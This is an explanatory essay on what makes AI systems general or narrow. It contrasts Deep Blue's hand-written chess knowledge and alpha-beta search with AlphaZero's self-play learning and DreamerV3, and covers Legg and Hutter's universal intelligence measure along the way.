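# Generality in learning systems: why great skill at one task can come with none at another

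## What can be general: a program, a learning algorithm or a trained model

Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks that an artificial intelligence system can do. It varies enormously between systems, and those with great skill at one task have often had none at another. A standard example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that the machine could win at chess but "can't recognize, much less pick up, a chess piece". It also could not discuss the game it had just won.

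This is puzzling because people who do well on tests of reasoning usually also do well on tests of language and spatial thinking. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces this correlation back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who named the common factor *g*. Any person able to beat Kasparov could also tell a bishop from a pawn. Deep Blue's strength at chess must therefore have come from something other than a human kind of general ability.

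McDermott was willing to call Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, and his only complaint was that it was so narrow. He thought it was a bad argument to say, as many commentators did in 1997, that it had no intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of move sequences without understanding any of them. Any real explanation of intelligence, he wrote, must build it out of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as the firing of a single neuron is not. If a grandmaster's insight came from comparing the position with 10,000 remembered ones, a computer making the same comparison would look just as mechanical as Deep Blue.

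### Program, training algorithm and trained model

When a system is criticized as narrow, it matters what exactly is narrow. Deep Blue was largely a hand-written program. Engineers worked out how a computer could play chess and coded that method, and such a program does what its engineers provided for. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

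For most current systems, engineers instead write a training algorithm, a procedure that uses data to set the internal numbers of a network. Each run produces a trained model, a network with those numbers fixed. The algorithm's breadth is the range of tasks for which it can produce a competent model, while the model's breadth is the range of tasks that this one network can do without further training.

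A learning algorithm can be general even when the models it trains are not. Suppose an engineer runs the same algorithm on three collections of pictures to train models for image classification, the task of assigning a picture to one of a set of named classes.

| Pictures supplied in the run | What the trained model can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, labelled 0 to 9 | Read a digit | Name a bird |
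| Photographs of 200 bird species, labelled by species | Name those birds | Judge whether a leaf is diseased |
| Photographs of leaves, labelled healthy or diseased | Judge a leaf | Read a digit |

The algorithm is broad, at least across tasks of sorting pictures, but every model it has produced is narrow. The bird model cannot read a digit because each of its 200 outputs stands for a species of bird. Given a picture of a 7, it will still return the name of a bird. If the engineer pooled the three collections and trained a single network on all 212 classes, the same algorithm would produce a broader model than any of the others. So the fact that an algorithm can learn many tasks does not imply that a network exists that can do them all.

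### The parts of a training algorithm

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An image, for example, enters as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. It passes the output to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer gives the answer, such as one score per class. Before training, the weights are random and the answers are useless, so everything the network learns to do depends on changing the weights.

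The meaning of "training algorithm" varies. *Applied Math and Machine Learning Basics*, the opening part of a draft textbook on deep learning, describes machine learning as specifying a model, designing a cost function that measures how well it fits reality, and using a training algorithm to minimise the cost. Here the term covers only the last step. For questions about breadth, it is more useful to apply the term to the whole procedure that sets the weights, including the source of the data, the objective (what gets scored) and the update rule.

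The usual update rule is gradient descent. For each weight, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, with *L* for the error, *w* for the weights and η for the size of the step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

A network with a single weight *w* turns an input *x* into the output *wx*. If the input is 2, the correct output is 6 and the weight starts at 1, the network outputs 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing the weight slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the squared error drops to 0.64. One more step takes the weight to 2.92, close to the ideal value of 3. Training a large network repeats this process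 on fresh batches of examples, adjusting millions or billions of weights at once.

This rule will reduce any error whose slope a computer can calculate, whether the task involves birds, chess or words. That makes it the most general part of the procedure. The data and the objective make a training run specific to particular tasks.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer, and the objective penalises the network for departing from it. Image classification usually works this way. In ImageNet-1k, the standard test, each photograph has one of 1,000 labels, and training raises the score the network gives to the correct label.

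In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called the reward instead of a correct answer. The update then makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with treats. In one of their small examples, the agent can choose up or down and gets a reward whenever its action differs from the one before, so it has to learn from the rewards alone that it should alternate. Reward can also arrive late. In their example of a playground slide, climbing earns no reward, sliding down earns a large one and resting at the bottom earns a small one, so an agent that maximises only its next reward never plans to climb.

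Legg and Veness (2011) remark in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that almost any problem fits this scheme, from a game of chess to writing a prize-winning novel. This makes the framework general, but an agent trained on the slide has still learned nothing about writing novels.

### Degrees of breadth, and doing against learning

Breadth is a matter of degree, but some schemes divide systems into only two categories. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to grade AI systems, contrasts a 2023 classification by Morris and colleagues, which has only the levels "narrow" and "general", with a 2025 one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-way split and proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

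Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of superhuman AI, also treat generality as a sliding scale. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* they place Deep Blue low on the scale because it could not even play checkers. They place AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, higher because a variant of its algorithm went on to excel at chess and Atari video games. But it was the algorithm that carried over, so they are comparing the breadth of a program with the breadth of a learning method. A companion piece, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), calls ChatGPT more general than earlier systems and says that whether it counts as generally intelligent depends on what one means by the phrase.

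People who call a system general may mean that it can learn. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, distinguish actual generality, which concerns the skills an agent already has, from potential generality, which concerns those it could acquire. Psychologists had met this problem long before. Legg and Hutter quote H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" and ask whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that speed has to count, because an agent with unlimited time could solve many problems by trying every possible solution. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and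 information.

Once training stops, a model's weights stay fixed, so it still cannot do tasks that the learning algorithm could have taught it but didn't. Language models are a partial exception, since they can pick up some tasks from instructions or examples in their input. A test of a trained model measures what it can do now, so a low score does not show how well the same algorithm would do with other data.

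A high score can also mislead. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can reach places she has never been, find a way around rush-hour traffic or even lay out the streets of another town. If they were tested only on the trip to the hardware store, Alice would do at least as well as Beth. Similarly, testing a trained model only on practised tasks cannot show whether it has memorised solutions or learned something more general, like Beth's map. Finding that out requires testing it on unfamiliar tasks.

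Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should judge a system's generality by how much it learns, not how much it knows, though they do not claim to know how such learning works. They write that "there isn’t yet a mature formal theory" of generality. They say loosely that a more general intelligence predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, but they have no way to count environments and challenges that would make this a definition.

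### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt at a formal definition is older than their remark, and they mention it in a note. Legg and Hutter first boiled psychologists' definitions of intelligence down to one idea, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then took "wide range" as literally as they could and included every environment that a computer program can describe, as long as the total reward it pays out never exceeds 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

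$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *E* is the set of all these environments, μ is one of them, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

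The weights have to differ, since infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted answer is 10. An answer of 58 would be marked wrong, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

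Deep Blue scores badly on this measure, in line with McDermott's verdict. Chess is one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it gets a little reward in a vast number of environments, including the simple ones that carry the most weight.

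However, no one can calculate the score. Establishing *K* for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without producing a result. A classic theorem shows that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Veness therefore estimated the measure by sampling. They generated environment programs from random bits, which made long programs rarer in the proportion the measure requires. They discarded any program that exceeded 1,000 steps in a cycle and averaged the rewards that several agents earned in the rest.

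Their experiment also required choosing a programming language, which the formula leaves open. The length of a program depends on its language, so a language built around lists shortens the programs for environments with lists in them and gives those environments more weight. Legg and Veness hoped that the effect would be tolerable in practice. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent whose behaviour a computer can calculate, even one that does nothing, some choice of language brings it arbitrarily close to the top score. Such a language gives overwhelming weight to an environment that stops all reward forever as soon as the agent departs from the favoured behaviour. These languages are contrived, but Leike and Hutter knew of no accepted criterion for a natural one.

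Others object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

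Later proposals no longer try to cover everything. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks, meaning a list of tasks with a probability for each. They acknowledge that an average alone hides a lot. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two agents, A and B, that both average 0.625 on six tasks. They count B as more general because they take generality to mean covering all tasks up to some level of difficulty, although A looks broader because it scores something on every task while B fails two outright. B consistently solves the easy items and does worse on the hard ones, while A fails some items at every level of difficulty and gets everything in one domain wrong.

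Whichever formula is used, someone has to choose the tasks. If the task distribution contained only chess games, Deep Blue would score near the top. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every notion of general intelligence depends on such a choice, and that even a very small change in the distribution can mean a system no longer counts as general.

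## Deep Blue: chess skill written in by hand

The Deep Blue that beat Kasparov in 1997 was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chips that could only play chess. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three of its engineers, describes how the machine divided the work. One processor searched the first few moves ahead and passed the resulting positions to the others. These searched a few moves further and passed their own positions to the 480 chips, each of which could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The usual figure for the whole machine is 200 million positions a second. It approached that speed in quiet positions, but averaged 126 million over the longer searches of the match.

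Deep Blue followed a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that a chess program needs a move generator, which lists the possible moves; an evaluation function, which scores how good a position looks; and a search, which uses those scores to choose a move.

### Minimax and alpha-beta search

If a computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game, it would need no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. It could score each final position as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and then work backwards. Chess has far too many lines for that, so Shannon proposed stopping after a limited number of moves and estimating how good each resulting position is, usually in units of a pawn.

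The rule for working backwards is minimax. On the program's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the program can move to. On the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the position the opponent can move to that is worst for the program, because the opponent will choose that one.

Alpha-beta search finds a move as good as the one minimax finds, but it skips positions that cannot affect the choice. Suppose the program has three possible moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the search stops after those replies. Positive scores favor the program.

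| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −2 | skipped | −2 or lower |
| C | +2 | +4 | +2 |

The program starts with A. The opponent would choose the reply that leads to +1, so A is worth +1. The program then tries B and finds that the first reply leaves it two pawns down. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth −2 at most, whatever the other reply leads to. The program already has a move worth +1, so it drops B without looking at the other reply. The opponent's best reply to C leads to +2, so the program plays C.

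How much this saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with C, it could also have dropped A as soon as it evaluated the reply worth +1. With the best order throughout, it would have evaluated four positions instead of five.

The saving grows very quickly with depth, which programmers count in half-moves, each a single player's turn. If every position offers *w* moves and the search goes *d* half-moves deep, minimax evaluates *w*^*d* final positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering evaluates only about 2*w*^(*d*/2). Alpha-beta can therefore look about twice as far ahead for the same work. A chess position offers about 40 moves, so minimax alone would have to evaluate 40¹², or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, positions to look 12 half-moves ahead. Deep Blue would have needed more than 4,000 years to do that for one move. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta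 needs to evaluate only about 8 billion positions, and Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion in three minutes, the average time allowed for a move. Its ordering was not perfect, but Campbell and colleagues report that a three-minute search reached an average depth of 12.2 half-moves.

### Deeper searches of forcing lines

Stopping every line at the same depth leads to mistakes. If the last half-move is a queen taking a pawn, the program counts the pawn as a gain, even if the opponent can take the queen next. Deep Blue therefore searched past the normal limit through captures and some checks until the position settled, a technique called quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which adding quiescence search improved a program's play as much as searching four half-moves deeper. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four more half-moves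 can multiply it by a thousand.

Deep Blue also searched further along lines in which one player kept forcing the other's replies. A move with only one good reply earned credit, and once a line had built up enough credit, the program searched it more deeply. Some of these lines reached about 40 half-moves. To make this possible, the engineers gave up about two half-moves of depth everywhere else, partly because strong human players can calculate certain lines much further than any machine could search every line.

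### Eight thousand features

However deep it goes, the search relies on the evaluation function at the end of each line. Deep Blue's was essentially a sum over about 8,000 features:

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_i w_i \, f_i(p)$$

Here *p* is a chess position, each *f* detects a pattern in it and each *w* is the value of that pattern. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, and others were much more complicated. The machine scaled some of the values according to which pieces were still on the board.

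The table for rooks is an example of the work involved. For each column of the board, the chip looked up a value that depended on whether an enemy pawn stood there, which of four kinds of obstruction the rook faced, whether the player's own pawn stood there, how many rooks (none, one or two) were free of the player's own pawns, and how close the column was to the centre. These factors gave 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations. A separate rule gave a rook about half the value of an open column if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. According to Campbell and colleagues, this rule was critically important in the second game of the match, which Deep Blue won.

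People had to think of all these features. Hsu, who designed the chips, joked about his ignorance of the game in the title of a talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. He set out to put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip, then add terms for every known weakness of computer players. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalls that grandmasters played against the machine to find its weaknesses, and the team then tried to put each weakness into words and fix it. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000.

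The openings were also largely human work. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three colleagues compiled a book of about 4,000 opening positions, which Deep Blue checked overnight. In positions outside the book, the machine gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that had done well in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. For endgames, it had tables covering every position with five or fewer pieces, but these played no critical role in the match.

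### What the team tuned from data

Campbell and colleagues set most of the features and weights by hand, but they used automated tools in two cases. They used one tool to adjust the weights of selected features and see whether the weights settled on stable values. When the weights did not settle, the team re-examined the feature, and they redesigned several, including those for king safety. The other tool adjusted the weights for the pawns that shelter a king and showed that the team's values were too low, so the team raised them before the match. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, credit some of the tuning to Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher who had already written a backgammon program that played about as well as the best players.

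This tuning could make Deep Blue better at chess but could not teach it anything else. It changed the weights *w* in the formula above, but not the patterns *f*. Every pattern was a fact about chess pieces on 64 squares, so the formula could only score chess positions, whatever the weights. No change to the weights could have let Deep Blue accept a photograph or a sentence as input.

The team also could not add features to the finished chips. The chips had a connection for an external circuit that could have recognised new features, but the team never used it. Using it would still have required someone to decide which features the circuit should look for.

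### What would carry over to another game

Some parts of Deep Blue were less specific to chess than its evaluation function. Alpha-beta search works for any game in which two players take turns, both can see the whole position and one player's gain is the other's loss. The example with moves A, B and C would apply equally to any such game. The table shows what would happen to each component if engineers adapted Deep Blue to another one.

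| Component | Use in another game |
|---|---|
| Minimax and alpha-beta search | Works unchanged |
| Deeper search of forcing lines | Works where it relies only on scores; the rules about checks and advanced pawns do not |
| Move generator | Needs new rules and new wiring |
| Evaluation features and weights | Need replacing with knowledge of the new game |
| Opening book and endgame tables | Need new data |
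| The 480 chess chips | No use |
| The 30 general-purpose processors | Can run a new program |

The move generator was in effect a silicon chessboard, with one cell per square and wires between the cells that followed the way chess pieces move. Hsu ended his slides by asking whether shogi, or Japanese chess, might be next. The search method would have worked for shogi, but the chip would have had to be redesigned.

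Alpha-beta search may also apply to a game without being enough to play it well. In *AI as Sport*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1997) noted that Go has up to 361 possible moves in a position. With that many moves, the 23 billion positions that Deep Blue could examine in three minutes would cover only about seven half-moves, even with perfect move ordering. McCarthy argued that Go players divide the board into regions, analyse each somewhat separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs considered only the board as a whole.

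McCarthy also imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, because they divide every problem into parts, while programs built on the existing principles would be unable to search deeply. The pieces would move by the same rules, so if he was right, this small change to the task would have shown how much the programs relied on the size of the board.

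Seventeen years after the match, *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) noted that many people had expected Deep Blue's victory to lead to programs that could win at any game, but that programs had still not mastered Go. Later programs did so by learning from data how to evaluate positions, instead of relying on people to write the evaluation.

### What more speed would buy

One of Hsu's original goals was to see what would happen if he made an earlier chess machine a thousand times faster. The gain in depth is easy to estimate. If each additional half-move multiplies the number of positions by *b*, a machine that is *S* times faster can look further ahead by

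$$\Delta d = \frac{\log S}{\log b}$$

half-moves. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, published two contrasting views of the match, one by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan and the other by Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata, both computer scientists. Simon and Munakata estimated that *b* was perhaps four or five for Deep Blue, once alpha-beta and its other shortcuts had done their work.

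| Speed-up | Extra half-moves if *b* = 5 | Extra half-moves if *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 | 10.0 |

A hundredfold speed-up was already possible in the 1990s for anyone willing to pay for it. Hsu noted that IBM's supercomputer came in versions with over 4,000 processors, and that Deep Blue used only 30.

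Searching deeper would have helped Deep Blue at chess. Schaeffer and Plaat describe how Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn by giving check indefinitely. Deep Blue had allowed the draw because the drawing line lay slightly beyond the depth of its search. But the benefit of each extra half-move may shrink as the search deepens. DeCoste (1997), in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, cited research that found significantly diminishing returns from a depth of about ten half-moves, so he doubted before the rematch that Deep Blue's approach would be enough to beat Kasparov.

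No amount of speed would have enabled Deep Blue to do a new task. A faster machine would have examined more chess positions, scored them with the same features and returned a chess move. The project's first machine, ChipTest, examined 50,000 positions a second in 1986, and the 1997 Deep Blue was 2,000 to 4,000 times faster. In those eleven years the project went from student work to a match win over the world champion, but its machines could still only play chess.

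### The dispute over what the win showed

Much of the dispute was over whether "blind" search ruled out intelligence. McDermott thought it did not, and compared the critics to someone who says an airplane does not really fly because it does not flap its wings.

Kasparov had raised the issue after the 1996 match, in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. He was astonished when Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a way that seemed to show real understanding. He later learned the program had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so by its calculation the move was not a sacrifice. He asked whether a move is intelligent if a computer makes it for completely different reasons than he would.

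Seirawan took the result as proof that "brute calculating ability" could match a human's mental faculties. Simon and Munakata thought this left out most of the explanation. Deep Blue had only doubled its speed since losing in 1996, which they estimated let it search a fraction of a half-move deeper. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched the rematch noticed a qualitative change in its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement must have come from better chess knowledge.

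The engineers' accounts support them. Campbell and colleagues spent the vast majority of their time between the two matches on the evaluation function. Hsu wrote that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but that the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead. A post on the Computer Chess Club, an online forum, reports a talk in which Hsu said that a single chip, slowed down by a factor of five to ten, still beat commercial programs 10–0, and that he credited the evaluation function.

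Still, the argument explains why the 1997 machine was better than the 1996 one, which already examined 50 to 100 million positions a second, but it does not show that the same knowledge would have beaten Kasparov on a slow computer. Hsu's slides describe search speed as apparently necessary. Six games are also not a very reliable test. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played better chess overall but failed to take his chances.

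Deep Blue looks narrower the more its skill is credited to knowledge rather than search. The search that critics dismissed as blind would work in other games, while the knowledge that Simon and Munakata admired was only about chess. They remarked that Deep Blue had far more knowledge relative to the size of its subject than most AI systems of the time.

People even disagreed about whether Deep Blue counted as AI. IBM said on its website that it did not. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that IBM seemed to be equating AI with the imitation of human thought. Chess was one of the field's original problems, and researchers had developed alpha-beta search and evaluation functions in the 1950s for problems like it. Korf argued that this combination deserved to be called AI if any technique did.

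McCarthy accepted that computer chess was part of AI but thought that the pursuit of tournament wins had spoiled it as science. Researchers had often compared chess to the fruit fly, a simple animal that geneticists had used to make many discoveries. In McCarthy's view, computer chess had developed as genetics would have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. Early programs selected promising moves and rejected moves similar to ones that had failed elsewhere. Programmers later dropped these methods because brute force, or checking everything, worked better on fast computers. McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation so that programmers would have to return to such ideas. Hans Berliner, a computer chess researcher at Carnegie Mellon, took the opposite view in Science News (1997), calling brute force "a practical way of doing things".

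Simon and Munakata thought harder problems would depend on recognising patterns, and that people could not write all those patterns into a program, especially one that needed constant updating. They wanted future systems to learn from published games and from their own analyses. Campbell told Scientific American that when he joined IBM in 1989, the learning methods available for game-playing programs were too primitive to help much.

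## AlphaZero: one learning algorithm, a separate network for each game

By 2017 the learning methods that Campbell had found too primitive in 1989 could beat the best hand-written chess programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The program, from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go given only the rules.

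AlphaZero came out of DeepMind's work on Go. AlphaGo, which beat the professional player Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games, which its successor AlphaGo Zero did not use. AlphaZero also dropped several tricks that depended on the structure of Go. For example, rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, so AlphaGo Zero could make eight training examples out of each one. This doesn't work in chess because pawns move only forwards, and AlphaZero did without it in all three games.

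### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero trains by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system creates its data by playing against itself. In place of Deep Blue's 8,000 features it has a neural network with two outputs. One output, **p**, gives a probability for each possible move. The other, *v*, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

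1. The network takes in the current position and outputs **p** and *v*.
2. A search uses these outputs to look ahead, running 800 simulations per move. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**.
3. The program picks a move at random in proportion to **π**, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules give the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
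4. Gradient descent changes the weights so that **p** moves closer to **π** and *v* moves closer to *z*. The next games use the new weights.

The search in step 2 is Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move on the way there. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for choosing which move to follow. At each position the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest value of

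$$Q(a) + k \, P(a) \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gives it, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *N* is the total for all moves. The factor *k* stays close to 1.25 in a search of this size.

Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position. Sixty tried move A, which has a probability of 0.6 and an average value of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five tried move B, which has a probability of 0.3 and an average value of 0.45. The formula gives about 0.67 for A and 1.08 for B, so the next simulation tries B, even though A has the higher average value so far. If B keeps doing worse, its score falls as its visits increase, and the search returns to A. A move with a tiny probability may get no visits at all, so the search can ignore most legal moves.

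Because the search looks ahead, **π** is usually a better guide to the right move than **p**, so training on **π** gives the network some of the benefit of the search. The improved network then makes the next search better. At the start the weights are random and so is the play, but the rules still determine who won, so the network has correct results to learn from.

AlphaZero's search averages many evaluations, and Silver and colleagues suggest that a neural network's errors tend to cancel out in the average. Deep Blue's minimax search passes back a single score from the end of a line of play, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move.

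### The loss function

The error that gradient descent reduces in step 4 is

$$L(w) = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c \, \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. The second is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those from the search. The third is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant *c*. It discourages large weights, a standard way to keep a network from fitting noise in its training data.

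In a position with three legal moves, the network might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predict a result *v* of 0.2. The search runs 200, 560 and 40 of its 800 simulations on them, so **π** is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and the player goes on to win. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is about 1.10, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched **π** exactly. The update therefore raises *v* and shifts probability towards the second move.

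The formula needs only a list of possible moves, a search that ranks them and a result at the end of the game, none of which is specific to chess.

### The results of December 2017

The figures below come from the December 2017 preprint; a later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2018. Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs for chess and shogi respectively, both worked much like Deep Blue.

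| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |
| Opponent in the final 100 games | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training |
| Wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |
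| Positions searched per second | 80,000 | 40,000 | not given |
| Opponent's positions per second | 70 million | 35 million | not given |

The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games and 64 newer TPUs to adjust the weights. A single chip would have needed about five years to play the chess games. In the final matches, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs, and each program had a minute per move. The Go result is the least decisive because AlphaZero faced a version trained for far less time than DeepMind's strongest earlier Go programs.

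Deep Blue searched roughly 1,600 times as many positions per second as AlphaZero. AlphaZero is therefore much stronger support than Deep Blue for Simon and Munakata's case for knowledge over speed, although its knowledge is stored in weights that no one wrote by hand.

### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of each game that was built into AlphaZero rather than learned. The largest item is the rules, which the search uses to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game has ended and to score it.

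People also designed the format of the inputs and outputs. The network receives a position as a stack of planes, which are grids with one number per square. In chess, one plane marks the player's pawns, another the player's knights, and so on for the six kinds of piece on each side. The stack covers the last eight positions, with further planes for information such as castling rights.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
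|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 119 planes of 8 × 8 | 362 planes of 9 × 9 | 17 planes of 19 × 19 |
| Moves in the output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

The network outputs a chess move as a starting square and one of 73 ways to leave it: 56 along the lines a queen can take, eight knight's jumps and nine ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. When the team replaced this scheme with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost the same.

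The team also made two smaller adjustments. It used the typical number of legal moves in each game to scale the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, and it capped the length of games. The other settings were the same for all three games. All this describes how the games work, not how to play them well, whereas Deep Blue's engineers had to decide how much half-open columns and exposed kings were worth.

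### Why the chess network cannot play Go

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights every time. The training algorithm can therefore learn several games, but each trained network plays only one.

The AlphaZero researchers did not report testing one game's network on another, and the networks' input and output formats rule out doing so directly. The chess network takes in 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, while a Go position is encoded as 17 grids of 19 × 19, and none of the chess network's 4,672 outputs represents placing a stone. Engineers could attach new first and last layers, but those would begin with random weights, and the layers between them would have learned only from chess. Given the rules of Go, the search would make legal moves, but the network could not usefully guide the search until someone trained it on Go, nor could it identify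 what is in a photograph.

### DreamerV3: one group of settings for 150 tasks

A more recent algorithm called Dreamer can also learn different tasks, and its range is much wider than AlphaZero's. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested its third version on more than 150 tasks, including Atari video games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. For every task, they used the same hyperparameters (the settings people choose before training, such as the size of each gradient step). Reinforcement learning usually needs a lot of expert adjustment for each new kind of task.

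Dreamer trains three networks together. A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action, a critic estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model generates, so Dreamer needs less real experience.

Much of the work went into coping with signals of different sizes. A reward might be 1 in one task and 10,000 in another, and errors on the larger one would produce enormous changes to the weights. Dreamer therefore compresses many of the numbers it has to predict with the function

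$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x) \, \ln(|x| + 1)$$

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.21. Other techniques rescale the total reward that the actor tries to increase. Hafner and colleagues found that each technique was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others.

With these settings Dreamer matched or beat specialised algorithms on most of the benchmarks. It was also the first, to its developers' knowledge, to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples or a planned sequence of easier tasks. All ten training runs succeeded, each in about nine days on one graphics chip. The developers made the game somewhat easier by providing ready-made crafting actions and making blocks break faster. They also adjusted how often Dreamer reused old experience to suit the amount of play that each benchmark allowed, so its settings were not quite identical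 across benchmarks.

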